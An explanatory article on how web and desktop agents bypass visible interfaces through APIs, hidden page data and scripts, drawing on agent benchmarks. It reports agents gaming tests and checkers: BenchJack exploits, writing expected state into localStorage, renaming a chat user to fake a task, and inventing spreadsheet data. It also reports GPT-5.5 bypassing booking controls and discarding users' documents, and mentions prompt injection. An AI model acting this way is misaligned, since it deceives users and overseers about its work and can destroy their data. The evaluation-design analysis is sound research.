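Clicking also limits an agent's speed, because it has to wait for each page. An agent that calls the API directly can send hundreds of requests in a few seconds, and the server may start refusing them. Craft's agent handles large jobs in batches of perhaps 20 to 50 requests with short delays between them. Refused requests leave a job partly done, which is a minor problem when the agent is reading leave records but a serious one when it is paying refunds. If 30 of 40 refunds succeed and the agent then repeats the whole list, 30 customers get paid twice unless the server recognises the duplicates. The agent therefore has to record each result and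 retry only the refunds that failed.

The user also has less time to step in. During four minutes of clicking, someone watching could see the agent open the wrong employee's record and stop it. Two seconds of calls is too short for that, and the visible page may not change. Lù and colleagues argue that people should be able to pause an agent mid-task and redirect it. Short delays between batches protect the server but don't give the user enough time to do this. An agent can instead list the changes it plans to make and wait for approval.

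### Cancelling 40 orders

Suppose the kettle shop's manager tells an agent, "Cancel the 40 open orders for the £17 kettle. The supplier has stopped making it." On the administration site, each order has a "Cancel" button. For 38 orders, clicking it would bring up only "Are you sure?" For order 61022, the page would also show a warning that the parcel has already left the warehouse, so cancelling will refund the customer without stopping the delivery. For order 61035, the warning would be that cancelling also removes a £240 coffee machine from the same order. The page's script produces both warnings, and the server checks only that the manager is allowed to cancel orders.

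The agent cancels the first order by clicking, and the page shows no special warning. In the network log, the agent finds a POST request to `/api/orders/61001/cancel`. It sends the same request for each of the other 39 order numbers on the list. All of them succeed, and the agent reports 40 cancellations, as the manager asked. One customer now gets a free kettle, and another has lost a coffee machine she still wanted. This run would pass an outcome check that counts cancelled orders.

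Clicking through a few more orders first would probably not have revealed the problem. If the agent picks *k* of the 40 orders at random, the chance that it misses both warnings is (40 − *k*)(39 − *k*) / (40 × 39). It has a 5% chance of seeing a warning if it checks one order, and about a 15% chance if it checks three. It would need to check 12 orders to have a better than even chance of seeing at least one warning, and it could still miss the other.

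It would be better for the agent to use the API to read all 40 order records before cancelling anything. It could then look for orders that have already shipped or that contain other products, cancel the 38 ordinary ones and ask the manager about the other two. This works only if the records contain the relevant details and the agent checks for them. A more cautious agent could find the orders through the API and cancel them on the page, as Song and colleagues' hybrid agent did with the reviews. At ten seconds an order, the cancellations would take less than seven minutes. But using the page protects the customers only if the agent reads each dialog, because an agent that always presses "OK" will still cancel the two unusual orders.

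## Reading page source and other content the screen does not show

A browser often downloads more data with a page than the screen shows, so an agent can sometimes read the extra data without calling an endpoint. Reading it can't cancel an order or repeat a refund. However, the data may be unreliable, and in a test, hidden content may give away the answer.

### Where a page keeps undisplayed content

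Some of this content is in elements that the browser doesn't draw. A form may have hidden input fields, which send values such as an order number along with whatever the user types. Collapsed menus and inactive tabs also contain text that appears only after a click.

An element's attributes, the named settings inside its HTML tag, can also hold information the screen does not show. The `alt` attribute describes an image for people who can't see it, and `aria-label` names a control for software that reads pages aloud. Developers also store values for their scripts in attributes whose names begin with `data-`. Pages often embed larger blocks of data for scripts, such as a product's full record when only its name and price are displayed. Separate script files contain the page's logic and sometimes text the page will show later.

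*The Silent Spill* (2026), a study of sensitive data leaks, looked for access tokens and document identifiers in hidden fields, `data-` attributes and metadata tags. Each page was loaded in a browser before it was searched, so that the search included content added by scripts. An agent that copies everything from these places may include tokens or identifiers in its answer.

### How it reaches an agent

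An agent can look for hidden content by opening the page source, searching the DOM with a script or downloading a script file. It may also receive some hidden content in its observations without looking for it. *WebVoyager* (2024) describes an early agent that worked mainly from screenshots but also received, at every step, the text inside each button or link and sometimes the `aria-label`.

Agents that read the DOM can receive much more than the screen shows. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) notes that their observations may include content that is hidden, off-screen or made less noticeable to people. Such an agent may choose a button near the bottom of a page that a screenshot-based agent would have to scroll to find. The accessibility tree is more selective, but it includes image descriptions and control labels because it is meant to make pages usable without sight. An answer that contains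 information not shown on screen is therefore weak evidence that the agent went looking for it.

### A quiz and a stock level

Suppose a researcher wants to know how well an agent recognises places and gives it an online quiz. Each of the ten questions shows a photograph of a city and offers four names. In this invented quiz, the page's script has an entry like this for each question:

`{image: "q1.jpg", options: ["Lyon", "Porto", "Ghent", "Bath"], answer: 1}`

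JavaScript indexes start at zero, so `answer: 1` means Porto. An agent that reads the script can score 10 out of 10 without looking at a photograph. It still clicks the names through the intended interface, so its clicks look the same as those of an agent that recognised every city.

Without reading the script, an agent that recognises six cities and guesses the other four would average 6 + 4 × 0.25 = 7. One that recognises none would average 2.5. If both read the script, both score 10, so the researcher can't tell which is better at recognising cities.

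The quiz's developer could keep the answers on the server and have the page send each choice there for marking. But the first photograph might still have the description "Bridge over the Douro, Porto", and an agent whose observation includes image descriptions would get the answer without searching for it. Its score would be just as useless as a measure of vision, though the agent wouldn't have bypassed anything.

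Suppose a customer wants six of the £17 kettles for an office and asks an agent how many the shop has. The page displays "In stock", while the data embedded for its scripts includes `"stock": 4`. The hidden number is more useful than the label because the customer wants a fact about the shop, not a test of the agent's vision. The agent should still say where it found the number, because the shop hasn't offered it to customers as a reliable count.

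### When text gives away a visual task

Designers of visual tests have to check that an agent can't get the answer from text. *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024), a test of web agents' safety and trustworthiness, includes tasks in which the screenshot and the text give different information. In one, the agent has to count groups of rows that differ only in colour, so an agent with only text can't tell the groups apart. In another, the screenshot shows names and email addresses, while the accessibility tree also gives each contact's priority level.

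Researchers can also remove the screenshots and see how far the score falls. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) did this in *WebForge* with 934 tasks on automatically generated websites. Gemini 3 Pro completed 75.9% of the tasks with both the screenshot and the DOM, and 59.2% with the DOM alone. Only some of the tasks can therefore require visual understanding, although Yuan and colleagues conclude that the tasks do require it. Even among the tasks rated highest for visual complexity, Gemini 3 Pro completed 55.8% with screenshots and 28.9% without them. The model didn't break any rule by using the DOM it was given, but a pass on one of these tasks isn't good evidence that it understood an image.

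Yuan and colleagues also tried to stop agents from finding answers in the websites' files. In one task, the agent has to book a wedding venue for the right date, number of guests and catering, then report the confirmation code. The site stores the code in Base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. If the agent makes a common mistake, such as choosing the wrong catering, the site gives it a different but equally plausible code, so the code it reports reveals the mistake.

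This gives little protection against an agent that reads the files. Yuan and colleagues call the Base64 step encryption, but anyone can decode Base64 without a key. As evidence that the defence works, they cite a run in which an agent got the code only after completing the booking. But that agent was following the intended steps, so the run doesn't show whether an agent that searched the files would fail.

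*WebFovea* describes an agent that can search a page for a word, as a person would with Ctrl+F, using a tool that scrolls to the match without returning any text. The test's organisers approved this tool on condition that the agent still read the answer from the screenshot. A second tool returns text near a label, but the agent's instructions allow it only for checking a value the agent has already read from the screenshot. Unlike the first limit, which is built into the tool, this one depends on the model following its instructions.

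### Playing a game and reading its code

Browser games often keep their state in the browser, where a script can read it. *AutoPILOT* (2026) builds a test from 120 games and gives the scoring program access to each game's state through an adapter that the agent can't use. In *10k challenge can ai finish a game*, vjeux's rules allow an AI to read pixels and use the mouse but not to read or change the game's memory. The AI may also write and run code, so it may still use a program to work out the moves from what is on the screen.

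The AI Village, a project in which AI Digest gives a group of agents shared goals, also ruled out code. In June 2026, an organiser told the agents that many of them had used solvers, programs that work out the moves, in the previous week's games. For AI Digest's *Beat the hardest game you can!* (2026), the organiser asked them to use the interface as a person would, without code or cheats. DeepSeek-V3.2, which couldn't see the screen, could use a text game's API as long as it chose its own moves. The organiser didn't mention reading page source in the message, but solvers cause a similar problem for a test of play, because a win then reflects the agent's programming more than its choice of moves.

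AI Digest's *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* describes GPT-5 struggling with Minesweeper because it lacked the necessary vision or spatial reasoning. If the game's script contained the mine positions, an agent could read them and clear the board without either skill.

*Building Browser Agents* (2025) reports an agent that completed 45 of the 53 challenges (85%) in WebGames, a test on which people score 95.7%. The paper attributes the eight failures to slow responses and limited vision. The challenges run entirely in the browser, and the total doesn't show how many the agent solved from images and how many from page text.

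Reading a game's code is a sensible method when the task is to find its faults, because the agent's skill at playing doesn't matter. *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (2026) describes an agent testing a shooting game. Reaching the later stages by playing would take many minutes and depend on luck, so the agent downloaded the source and used a script to access the game's internal state. It found a combo counter that was too high after the first kill and a boss's bullet that wrongly carried over into the next loop.

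### Ten audited tests

An agent may also be able to access a test's reference answers. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) presents BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to find ways of scoring highly on a test without doing its tasks. BenchJack maps how the test runs and scores an agent, searches the code for flaws, then builds an exploit and tries it. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run, and it can't alter the test beforehand.

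Wang and colleagues used BenchJack to audit ten widely used tests of agents, covering coding, web, desktop and other tasks. It found 219 flaws, which they sorted into eight classes:

| Flaw class | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the scoring program share an environment, so the agent can interfere with the scoring |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers during a run |
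| Remote code execution | The scoring program runs the agent's text as code |
| Prompt injection of the judge | The agent's answer contains instructions that influence the model marking it |
| Weak string matching | An answer passes because it contains the expected words, even if it is wrong |
| Evaluation logic gaps | The scoring program gives credit without checking that the agent did the task |
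| Trusting untrusted output | The scoring program relies on results that the agent could have written |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that its tasks don't require |

BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten tests without solving a task. On the tenth, AgentBench, which combines several kinds of task, the exploit worked on 300 of 903 tasks. In WebArena, the agent could access the reference answers, and BenchJack passed all 812 tasks. WebArena's outcome checks couldn't distinguish a copied answer from one the agent had found on the site.

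These results show that an agent could exploit the tests, but not how often ordinary agents do. BenchJack studied each test's code solely to raise the score, while an agent attempting a normal task may never discover the flaw. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown frontier models using these exploits in normal runs, and that some exploits may be hard for models to create. They do cite agents that cheated without a system like BenchJack. For example, the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 reportedly scored 81.4% on a software-repair test, but got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the projects' saved history. Because this was a coding test, it provides little evidence of how often web agents copy answers.

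Wang and colleagues then added a second coding agent to repair the flaws, and BenchJack audited each test again. One round of repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones. It could still pass 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, without solving them. Repairs worked better on WebArena, where the number of exploitable tasks fell from 812 to 52, and on OSWorld, a test of desktop tasks, where it fell from 369 to 29. Within three rounds, BenchJack could no longer exploit any task in either test.

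The repairs held best when the scoring program was well isolated from the agent. If both ran in the same environment, BenchJack could usually get around a change to the code. Even the zero for WebArena and OSWorld means only that BenchJack found no further exploit, and the repairs don't correct scores from earlier versions. Wang and colleagues also recommend checking a test before release by running an agent that gives only empty answers. If it scores above zero on any task, the scoring is faulty.

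### Stale, wrong and planted content

Hidden content can also mislead an agent that has a good reason to read it. The kettle's stock figure may be hours old if the browser or server has saved a copy of the page. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) describes a way to detect this in tests of AI search agents. The researchers put codes in their test pages and change the codes whenever the content changes, so the code in an agent's answer shows which version it used. A real shop's page has no such codes, but an agent can reload it and check whether the stock figure has changed.

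An agent may misinterpret even an up-to-date figure. For example, a stock count of four kettles might include two that other customers have reserved. Errors in hidden content can also last longer because customers don't see them and so don't complain. A shop may replace a photograph but keep the hidden description of the old one.

Some sites deliberately make the text in the DOM differ from what they display. WebFovea describes sites where the DOM contains rarely used characters that appear as digits only in the site's own font, so the screenshot is the better source for those digits. Its text-reading tool replaces each such character with a question mark and reports how many it replaced. On one site, these characters made up only 3.5% of a line, but they were the value the agent needed.

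Someone may also plant content for agents to find. A seller could hide false praise for a kettle in the page, or add an instruction to ignore the user's budget, which is known as prompt injection. *Mind the Web* (2025) explains that how an agent observes a page affects which attacks can reach it. An agent that reads the DOM may receive text that no shopper sees, while one that uses screenshots may be misled by text in an image. Using both lets the agent compare them but exposes it to both kinds of attack. If the hidden data give a stock of four and the page displays "Sold out", the agent should report the conflict instead of assuming the more detailed source is right.

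## Running scripts and changing stored or displayed state

Reading a page's code doesn't change the site, but an agent that can also run code in the page can press its buttons, rewrite its text and alter its saved data. These actions have very different effects, but the agent's next screenshot may look the same after each one.

### Ways to run a script

Browsers include a developer console where a person can run JavaScript in the open page. Developers use it mainly for debugging. An agent usually has a separate tool that does the same job. *REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues, 2025), a test for web agents, offers two ways to control the browser. An agent can use Playwright to send clicks, typing and other ordinary input. It can also use the Chrome DevTools Protocol, a set of low-level browser commands, to change the DOM, run any script in the page, and intercept and modify the page's requests.

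An agent without a script tool may still be able to run scripts from the address bar. If it types `javascript:` followed by code, the browser runs that code in the current page.

### A disabled "Submit" button

Suppose an employee asks an agent to submit an £86 train fare on her company's expenses site. The site requires a receipt, which she hasn't given the agent. Until one is attached, the "Submit" button stays grey because its HTML tag contains the word `disabled`.

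The agent first tries to press the real button with the script `button.click()`. This would work like a mouse click on an enabled button, but the browser ignores the call on a disabled one without raising an error. The script tool still reports that the script ran. If the agent takes this as confirmation, it will tell the employee that it submitted the claim, even though the server never received it.

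The agent then runs `button.disabled = false`. The button turns blue, and when the agent clicks it, the handler sends the claim. The server can still reject the claim, but if it doesn't check for a receipt, the accounts department receives a claim without one. A tester might run the same script to find out whether the server checks.

A script can also display a confirmation message without sending anything. A claim form's code might contain one function that sends the claim and another, `showConfirmation()`, that displays "Claim submitted". An agent that calls only the second will see the message in its next screenshot, but the message will disappear when the page reloads.

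Changing stored data can make the false result last longer. Many sites use localStorage, which keeps named values in the browser between visits. If the expenses site stores the claim there with `"status": "draft"`, a script can change the value to `"submitted"`. A page that reads its status from localStorage will then show "Submitted" even after a reload. To find the mistake, the agent has to check data from the server, such as the list of claims in a fresh browser session.

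| What the script does | What the page shows | What the server has |
|---|---|---|
| Calls `click()` on the disabled button | No change and no error | No claim |
| Enables the button and clicks it; the server checks for a receipt | Probably an error message | No claim |
| Enables the button and clicks it; the server doesn't check | "Submitted" | A claim without a receipt |
| Calls the function that displays the confirmation | "Submitted" until the page reloads | No claim |
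| Changes the status in localStorage | "Submitted", even after a reload | No claim |

In this example, the agent could have avoided all five outcomes by asking the employee for the receipt.

### A hotel booking completed by script

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on long computer tasks, describes a run in which GPT-5.5 used several of these methods. The agent had to find a Paris hotel on a copy of a travel site, select the Deluxe Suite and stop before the user entered personal details. A promotional pop-up kept moving around the screen. The agent could see its close button in each screenshot, but the button had moved by the time the agent clicked.

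At step 53, the agent typed a `javascript:` address that downloaded the page's scripts and searched them for the hotel's name. By step 102, it had found endpoints that the page used internally. At step 135, it ran a script that used the browser's logged-in session to send a POST request to one of them, to open the checkout for that suite. Three steps later, it was on a checkout page whose address it had written itself, including the dates, number of guests and price. It declared the task finished and received full marks.

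OSWorld 2.0 says an agent working from separate screenshots can't reliably hit a moving target like this pop-up, however long it reasons. It still treats the run as a safety failure because the agent used the user's session to get around the controls for choosing a room. It argues that the agent should have kept to the visible controls, asked for help, or stopped and explained the problem.

The agent's last check was also weak. It described its final step as verifying the price, but it had just written that price into the URL. If the page took the price from the URL, the agent was only checking its own input.

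### When the checker reads state the agent can write

REAL has 112 tasks on copies of 11 well-known websites, including a shop modelled on Amazon and a ride service modelled on Uber. The sites keep their state in the browser's localStorage, so no server holds a separate record of a basket or a booking. When the agent finishes, it opens `/submit`, which captures the contents of localStorage. For tasks that change something, the checker compares the state before and after the run, and the agent passes only if every expected value matches exactly. For tasks that ask for information, a language model grades the answer against a rubric.

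Because REAL also lets agents run any script, an agent could write the expected values into localStorage. For example, an agent told to order two lamps could order one by clicking, look at how the site stored the order, and add the second with a script. The site's `/finish` address would help, since it displays the difference between the starting and current states. The checker would find two orders and pass the run.

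This is an inference from the test's design, not a reported case. Garg and colleagues describe more ordinary failures. One agent had to add two items to its basket but clicked the wrong button for the second, checked out with one item, and concluded that it had completed the task. The checker was useful there because the stored state didn't match the agent's conclusion. It would not be useful if the agent had changed the stored state to match.

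REAL's configuration options raise a similar problem. Researchers set them before a run by opening `/config` with query parameters, which control settings such as network delay, prices and deliberate errors. On the ride site, `error_booking_ride=true` makes a booking fail so that researchers can see how the agent responds. This is also an inference, but if an agent could open `/config` during the run and turn the error off, its score would not measure how it handles errors.

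Garg and colleagues criticise WebArena because agents can exploit shortcuts there that real sites don't offer. A writable store of results could be one such shortcut. *WAREX* (2025) uses REAL's language-model judge on the grounds that it is more accurate than the storage check. But a judge that relies on an agent's own account of a run can also accept a success that never happened.

One remedy would be to replay the agent's recorded clicks and typing in a fresh browser, without its scripts, and check whether the same state results. REAL allows this because its sites behave identically each time. Agents that legitimately use scripts would need a different check.

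Moving a site's state to a server protects it only if the agent can't write to it there. *OSWorld 2.0* keeps each copied website's state on a backend server, and the checker reads it from there, so changing localStorage alone wouldn't affect what the checker reads. But the backend also has a page where task authors can edit and save the state. If an agent could open that page during a run, it could edit the state directly. The team audits its tasks for such loopholes, including ones involving files, APIs and browser storage. It looks for them by hand, has coding agents write adversarial tests, and inspects trial runs.

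### The renamed colleague

*TheAgentCompany* (2024) reports that an agent changed stored data to fit its instructions. The test simulates a software company, with 175 tasks and colleagues played by language models. In one task, the agent had to question a particular person on RocketChat, the company's chat system. It couldn't find that person, so it renamed another user to match the name it was looking for.

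The new name changed the chat system itself, whereas a false "Submitted" message affects only the page. The instruction then appeared possible to follow, but the account still belonged to the wrong person. A checker that looked for a message to a user with the right name would have passed the run. The researchers describe the episode under the heading "Deceiving oneself", as an example of an agent inventing a shortcut that skips the hard part of a task. It is a single anecdote from an early test, so it doesn't show how often agents do this.

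*MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) includes a similar run, in which an agent had trouble navigating RocketChat programmatically. It decided to fill a spreadsheet with placeholder data based on typical roles and salaries instead of getting the information it needed from colleagues. A check that the file existed and had the right columns would not reveal that the agent had guessed its contents.

### Editing a document instead of using its program

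In desktop programs, too, what the window displays can differ from what the computer stores. A document open in LibreOffice, a free office suite, exists both as a file on disk and as a working copy in the program's memory. An agent can change the working copy through the menus and save it, or it can run a Python script that edits the file directly. If the program stays open, its window may still show the old version, and saving from that window can overwrite the script's changes. Similarly, a change to a settings file may not take effect until the program restarts, because many programs read these files only when they start.

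Researchers have studied this choice of routes mostly on *OSWorld*, a 2024 test with 369 tasks in real web and desktop applications. Many evaluations use only 361 of them, leaving out eight Google Drive tasks that are awkward to set up. Each task starts in a prepared state, such as an open slide presentation, on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) running Linux. When the agent finishes, a script checks the final state. In the original study, people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model completed about 12%. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on a corrected version of the test.

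In 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI examined how much of this score reflects skill with a graphical interface. One author inspected every task and recorded whether an agent could complete it in a terminal, or could replace much of the intended clicking with terminal commands and Python. A second author reviewed a random sample, and the published percentages are based on how often the two agreed.

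They found that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal. Some of these are deliberately about the command line, such as one where the user asks for help using it to force-quit a frozen program. In others, the intended route is less clear. For example, an agent can install an extension for the code editor VS Code through the menus or by running `code --install-extension` followed by the file's name.

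In about another 30% of tasks, an agent can use code for much of the work that the task's author expected it to do by clicking. In one task, the agent must fill each blank cell in a block of a spreadsheet with the value from the cell above. It has to look at the screen to find out which spreadsheet the user means, but a short Python script can do the rest. The two groups together make up roughly 160 tasks in a 361-task evaluation.

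These shares reflect two people's judgement of what the tasks permit. Epoch AI didn't count how often agents take the programmatic route, but it found that models with code-execution tools score considerably higher on the test's leaderboard. It also saw models without such a tool download the necessary software. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, installed `openpyxl`, a Python package for editing spreadsheets, for a task that involved collecting contact details from documents into a table.

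A higher OSWorld score can therefore come from better clicking, better programming or both. The difference hardly matters to a user who only wants the blank cells filled, but a high score may not predict how well the agent will work for a company whose software has no command line and no file format that a script can edit.

### What OSWorld 2.0 changed

The 2026 version is a separate and much harder test. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes for the original. They involve 31 copied websites as well as desktop programs, and average about 27 checkpoints each. Epoch AI, which tracks the results, counts a task as complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint. By that standard, the best agent in the paper, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks, though its average partial score was 54.8%.

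The team intended the test to focus on work through the graphical interface. It gave the models screenshots and had them act through a mouse and keyboard, but they could still use code by opening a terminal and typing into it. Code, APIs and files made up 78% of GPT-5.5's activity. For Claude Opus 4.7, these methods and the graphical interface each accounted for about 37%.

Scoring still depends on the final state. The team examined the agents' methods separately, using 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The agents bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of cases and extracted hidden application state in about 14%. Bypassing the interface isn't always a failure. In a separate analysis of how agents handled each task's challenges, the team counted workarounds consistent with the task as successes. The percentages come from only two models on unusually long tasks, so they aren't general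 rates for computer use.

In one task, an agent had to fill in a purchase-order workbook according to a manager's chat messages. GPT-5.5 directly edited the file's XML, the labelled text in which modern spreadsheets store their contents, and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Opus 4.7 stayed closer to the visible interface and kept the workbook's structure intact, but it missed one of the approvals.

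Agents can also endanger the copy of a document that a program holds in memory. In one run, GPT-5.5 had to put a spinning logo into a LibreOffice presentation. While editing the presentation's file and trying to get the program to work, it forcibly closed every LibreOffice process five times. When LibreOffice offered to recover the documents that had been open, the agent clicked "Discard" and confirmed. It received a partial score of 0.75. On a real user's computer, the same commands could have destroyed unsaved work in documents unrelated to the task.

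### Training an agent to mix clicks and commands

Agents that avoid code altogether would lose its advantages, but switching between code and the interface without a plan doesn't work well either. In OSWorld 2.0, MiniMax M3 switched most often of the four models in the behaviour analysis, and it scored zero on 45% of its runs. It was also a weaker model than GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7, so the switching may have been a symptom of its difficulties.

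In *HybridCUA*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried to directly train a model to choose between the graphical interface and a shell. They started from Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model that scored 38.8% on OSWorld with only the graphical interface. Adding a shell without further training reduced its score to 18.4%. Four other agents' scores fell by between 2.5 and 11.5 percentage points when they were given a shell.

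The researchers first trained the model on about 5,000 recorded runs that used only clicks, only shell commands or both. They then let it practise on 3,000 tasks with automatic checks. To decide where the shell was useful, they had a model attempt each task 16 times with each of these three methods. They ranked the methods by success rate, using the number of steps to separate near-ties, and labelled each task according to whether the shell offered a clear advantage.

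During training, the reward for a run was *R* = *R*<sub>acc</sub> + 0.1 × *R*<sub>CLI</sub>. *R*<sub>acc</sub> rewarded completing the task. *R*<sub>CLI</sub> was 1 if the agent succeeded and its use of the shell matched the label, and 0 otherwise. A successful run therefore received 0.1 less if the agent used shell commands where they had no clear advantage, or clicked through a task better suited to commands. A separate penalty applied to individual shell commands that failed.

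| Version of the 9B model | OSWorld score | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, clicks only | 38.8% | 31.6 |
| Untrained, clicks and shell | 18.4% | 22.1 |
| Trained, clicks only | 50.4% | 22.1 |
| Trained, clicks and shell | 53.6% | 14.0 |

Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from training, since the click-only version also gained 11.6 points. Adding the shell contributed another 3.2 points, or about 12 tasks, and cut average steps by more than a third. EvoCUA-32B, a larger click-only model, still scored higher, at 56.7%, but averaged 25 steps. Although the trained hybrid agent's shell training was all on Linux, it scored 36.0% on a Windows test, compared with 32.0% for the original model using only clicks.

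The agent learned to choose between commands and clicks depending on the task. It used commands for 84% of its steps in operating-system tasks and clicks for 74% of its steps in Chrome browser tasks. When formatting an essay, it clicked to bring the document's window forward, then used a Python package to set the font size and give the introduction, body and conclusion different line spacing. Finally, it closed an open menu and checked the formatting in the saved file.

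Across all tasks, the agent used commands for 98.4% of the steps in which it verified its results. Reading the file is a precise way to check a font size, but it may not reveal that a heading now runs off the page or that the open window still contains an older version. The reward doesn't cover such side effects unless a task's checker tests for them, so an agent that discarded the user's unsaved changes could receive the same reward as one that preserved them. Chen and colleagues ran their experiments on isolated virtual machines without real accounts, and note that using such an agent on real computers would require further evaluation, safeguards and human oversight.

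## When an indirect route completes the task and when it defeats it

A script that fills the blank cells of a spreadsheet gives the user what she asked for. A script that enables a greyed-out "Submit" button may send the accounts department an expense claim without a receipt. Both skip the visible controls, so skipping them can't be what makes a route wrong. Five questions are more useful for judging a route:

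1. Did the user, or the operator who set up the agent, restrict the method?
2. Is the method itself the point of the task?
3. Does the route produce the same lasting result, including any records and notices?
4. Does it reach data or functions that the user may not use?
5. Does the agent tell the user what it did?

A restriction is easiest to judge when somebody has written it down. Suppose the kettle shop's manager asks an agent to cancel 40 orders and adds, "Do it on the orders page, not through the API." An agent that uses the API anyway has disobeyed her, even if nothing goes wrong. She may want the page's warnings, or have a reason the agent can't guess. If the page stops working, the agent should ask her what to do, not treat the fault as permission to use the API.

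The operator can set limits too, for example by allowing the agent to use the API to read data but not to change anything. The manager can withdraw her own condition but usually not the operator's. Controlled tests can measure how often agents disregard such instructions.

### One edited address in two tasks

A shopper asks an agent to find the cheapest kettle in stock. The agent opens `/kettles?in_stock=1&sort=price_asc`, checks that the server applied the filter, and gives her the name and price of the first result. She didn't restrict the method and doesn't care which one the agent used. The shop's records are the same as if the agent had clicked the filter and sort controls, the catalogue is public, and the agent has hidden nothing that matters to her.

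The shop's design team then gives an agent the same task as a usability test. The team has moved the "In stock" box into a collapsed panel labelled "More options" and wants to know whether shoppers can still find it. The agent opens the same address, gets the same page and reports the same kettle. Four of the five answers haven't changed, but the method now matters because the team is testing the interface, and it learns nothing about the panel from this run.

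Suppose the team runs 20 sessions with the old layout and 20 with the new one. Agents that edit the address succeed in all 40, so the layouts look equally good. Agents that use the controls might succeed in 18 sessions with the old layout and 11 with the new one, which would show that the new layout is harder to use.

Ruling out edited URLs may not be enough, because an agent that reads the DOM may still go straight to the box inside the collapsed panel. The team therefore has to control what the agent observes as well as what it does, and it still needs some human shoppers to confirm that they have similar difficulties. Google removed the "navigate" action from its benchmark runs for a similar reason.

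### Testing a checkout with a broken button

Software interface testing checks whether a program's controls work. Suppose the shop releases a new checkout page and a developer tells an agent, "Check that customers can buy a kettle." Because of a bug in the release, the invisible lower half of the cookie notice covers the "Place order" button.

A browser delivers a mouse click to whatever element is on top at that point. A customer who tries to click the button therefore clicks the notice covering it, and nothing happens. The agent's first click fails the same way. It then runs `button.click()`, which triggers the button even though the notice covers it. The handler runs, the server records an order, and the page displays "Thank you for your order". The agent reports that the checkout works, but customers can't use it, except for the few who might reach the button with the Tab key and press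 Enter.

An outcome check would pass this run because the database contains a real order with the right item, price and delivery address. Other faults can disappear in the same way:

| Fault in the page | What a customer experiences | Indirect route that hides it |
|---|---|---|
| An invisible element covers the button | Clicking does nothing | Triggering the button by script |
| The page rejects valid postcodes and keeps the button disabled | The button stays grey | Enabling the button by script |
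| The button's handler fails to load | Clicking does nothing | Sending the order request directly |
| The "Checkout" link contains a spelling mistake | "Page not found" | Entering the correct address |
| The button lies outside the page on a phone | The customer can't reach it | Triggering the button by script |

Each of these indirect routes shows that the server can take an order, which the developer may already know.

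Testing tools have some protection against this mistake. Before an ordinary click, Playwright waits for the button to be visible, still, enabled and uncovered, and reports an error if that takes too long. A tester can turn these checks off or send a click event straight to the button. An agent that works around the error with a script discards the test result, because the error was the first sign of the fault.

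The mistake lasts longer when the agent is writing a test the team will keep. A developer might ask it to repair a failing checkout test. If the agent replaces the mouse click with a scripted one, the test will pass on later releases whether or not customers can press the button.

Scripts are still appropriate for some parts of testing. To test the "Place order" button, an agent can create an account and fill a basket through the API, then click the button with the mouse. This saves time and keeps unrelated faults from affecting the result. But the run doesn't show whether "Add to basket" works, so the agent should list the steps it performed through the page. A direct request is also the right way to check whether the server rejects an order with a negative quantity, since the page would stop the agent from entering one.

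The agent that tested a shooting game through its internal state found real faults in the score and the bullets, but this method couldn't show whether a player can reach the later stages. In the hotel booking from *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 got past a moving pop-up by sending a request to the site. This wasn't a test of the travel site, but if it had been, the checkout page at the end of the run would have hidden the fact that the pop-up was blocking the booking.

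The agent at the kettle shop could have used its scripted click well by reporting, "The 'Place order' button doesn't respond to the mouse because the cookie notice covers it. The server accepted an order when I triggered the button by script, so the fault is in the page." The developer would then have known that the checkout was broken and where to look.

### Records and notices

An indirect route can enter the right value and still leave out something people rely on later. Suppose a lawyer asks an agent to correct the payment terms in a contract while change tracking is on. When a person types the correction, the word processor marks it for the other side to see. A script that rewrites the text in the file normally doesn't mark the change. The new terms are correct, but the other side's lawyer may sign without noticing them, or notice later and suspect that somebody hid them.

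Whether an indirect route completes a task on a website depends on which steps the server performs and which the page's script performs. The "Approve" button on a personnel site might change the status of a leave request, email the employee and add the manager's name to the approval history. If the server does all this whenever the status changes, a direct request to change the status works as well as the button. If the page's script requests the email and history entry separately, an agent that sends only the status request approves the leave without telling the employee or recording who approved it. The agent can look for a missing entry by comparing the record with one that a person approved earlier, but it may be unable to tell whether the email went out.

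An indirect route can also create a false record. When a customer ticks "I have read this" below a list of exclusions, an insurance site might store the time of the tick. An agent that sends `exclusions_read=true` in its own request creates evidence that the customer read a list she never saw, and the insurer could use that evidence against her in a dispute. Ticking the box through the intended interface would create the same false record, so the agent has to show her the list first whichever route it takes.

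### Why a server's answer does not settle permission

When a server returns a record or accepts a change, the request has passed whatever checks the developer wrote, but the developer may have left out a check or written one incorrectly. Success is therefore only weak evidence that the owner allows the request. A refusal is usually better evidence that the owner doesn't allow it, because somebody probably chose to block that kind of request, though a fault can also cause a refusal.

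A site can carry out a request that the user isn't permitted to make. An insecure direct object reference is a flaw of this kind, which can let a customer open a stranger's order by changing its number. *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse*, by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and two US agencies, notes that such requests can change or delete another user's data as well as expose it. One of those agencies, CISA (2023), warns that attackers often exploit these flaws and have compromised the personal, financial and health information of millions of people.

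A US criminal case began with such a flaw. In *United States of America v. Andrew Auernheimer*, Judge Chagares (2014) describes how the telephone company AT&T tried to make logging in easier for iPad owners. Its servers recognised an iPad by the number of its SIM card, the chip that connects it to the mobile network. They sent the owner's browser to a web address containing that number and filled in her email address on the login page, so she only had to enter her password.

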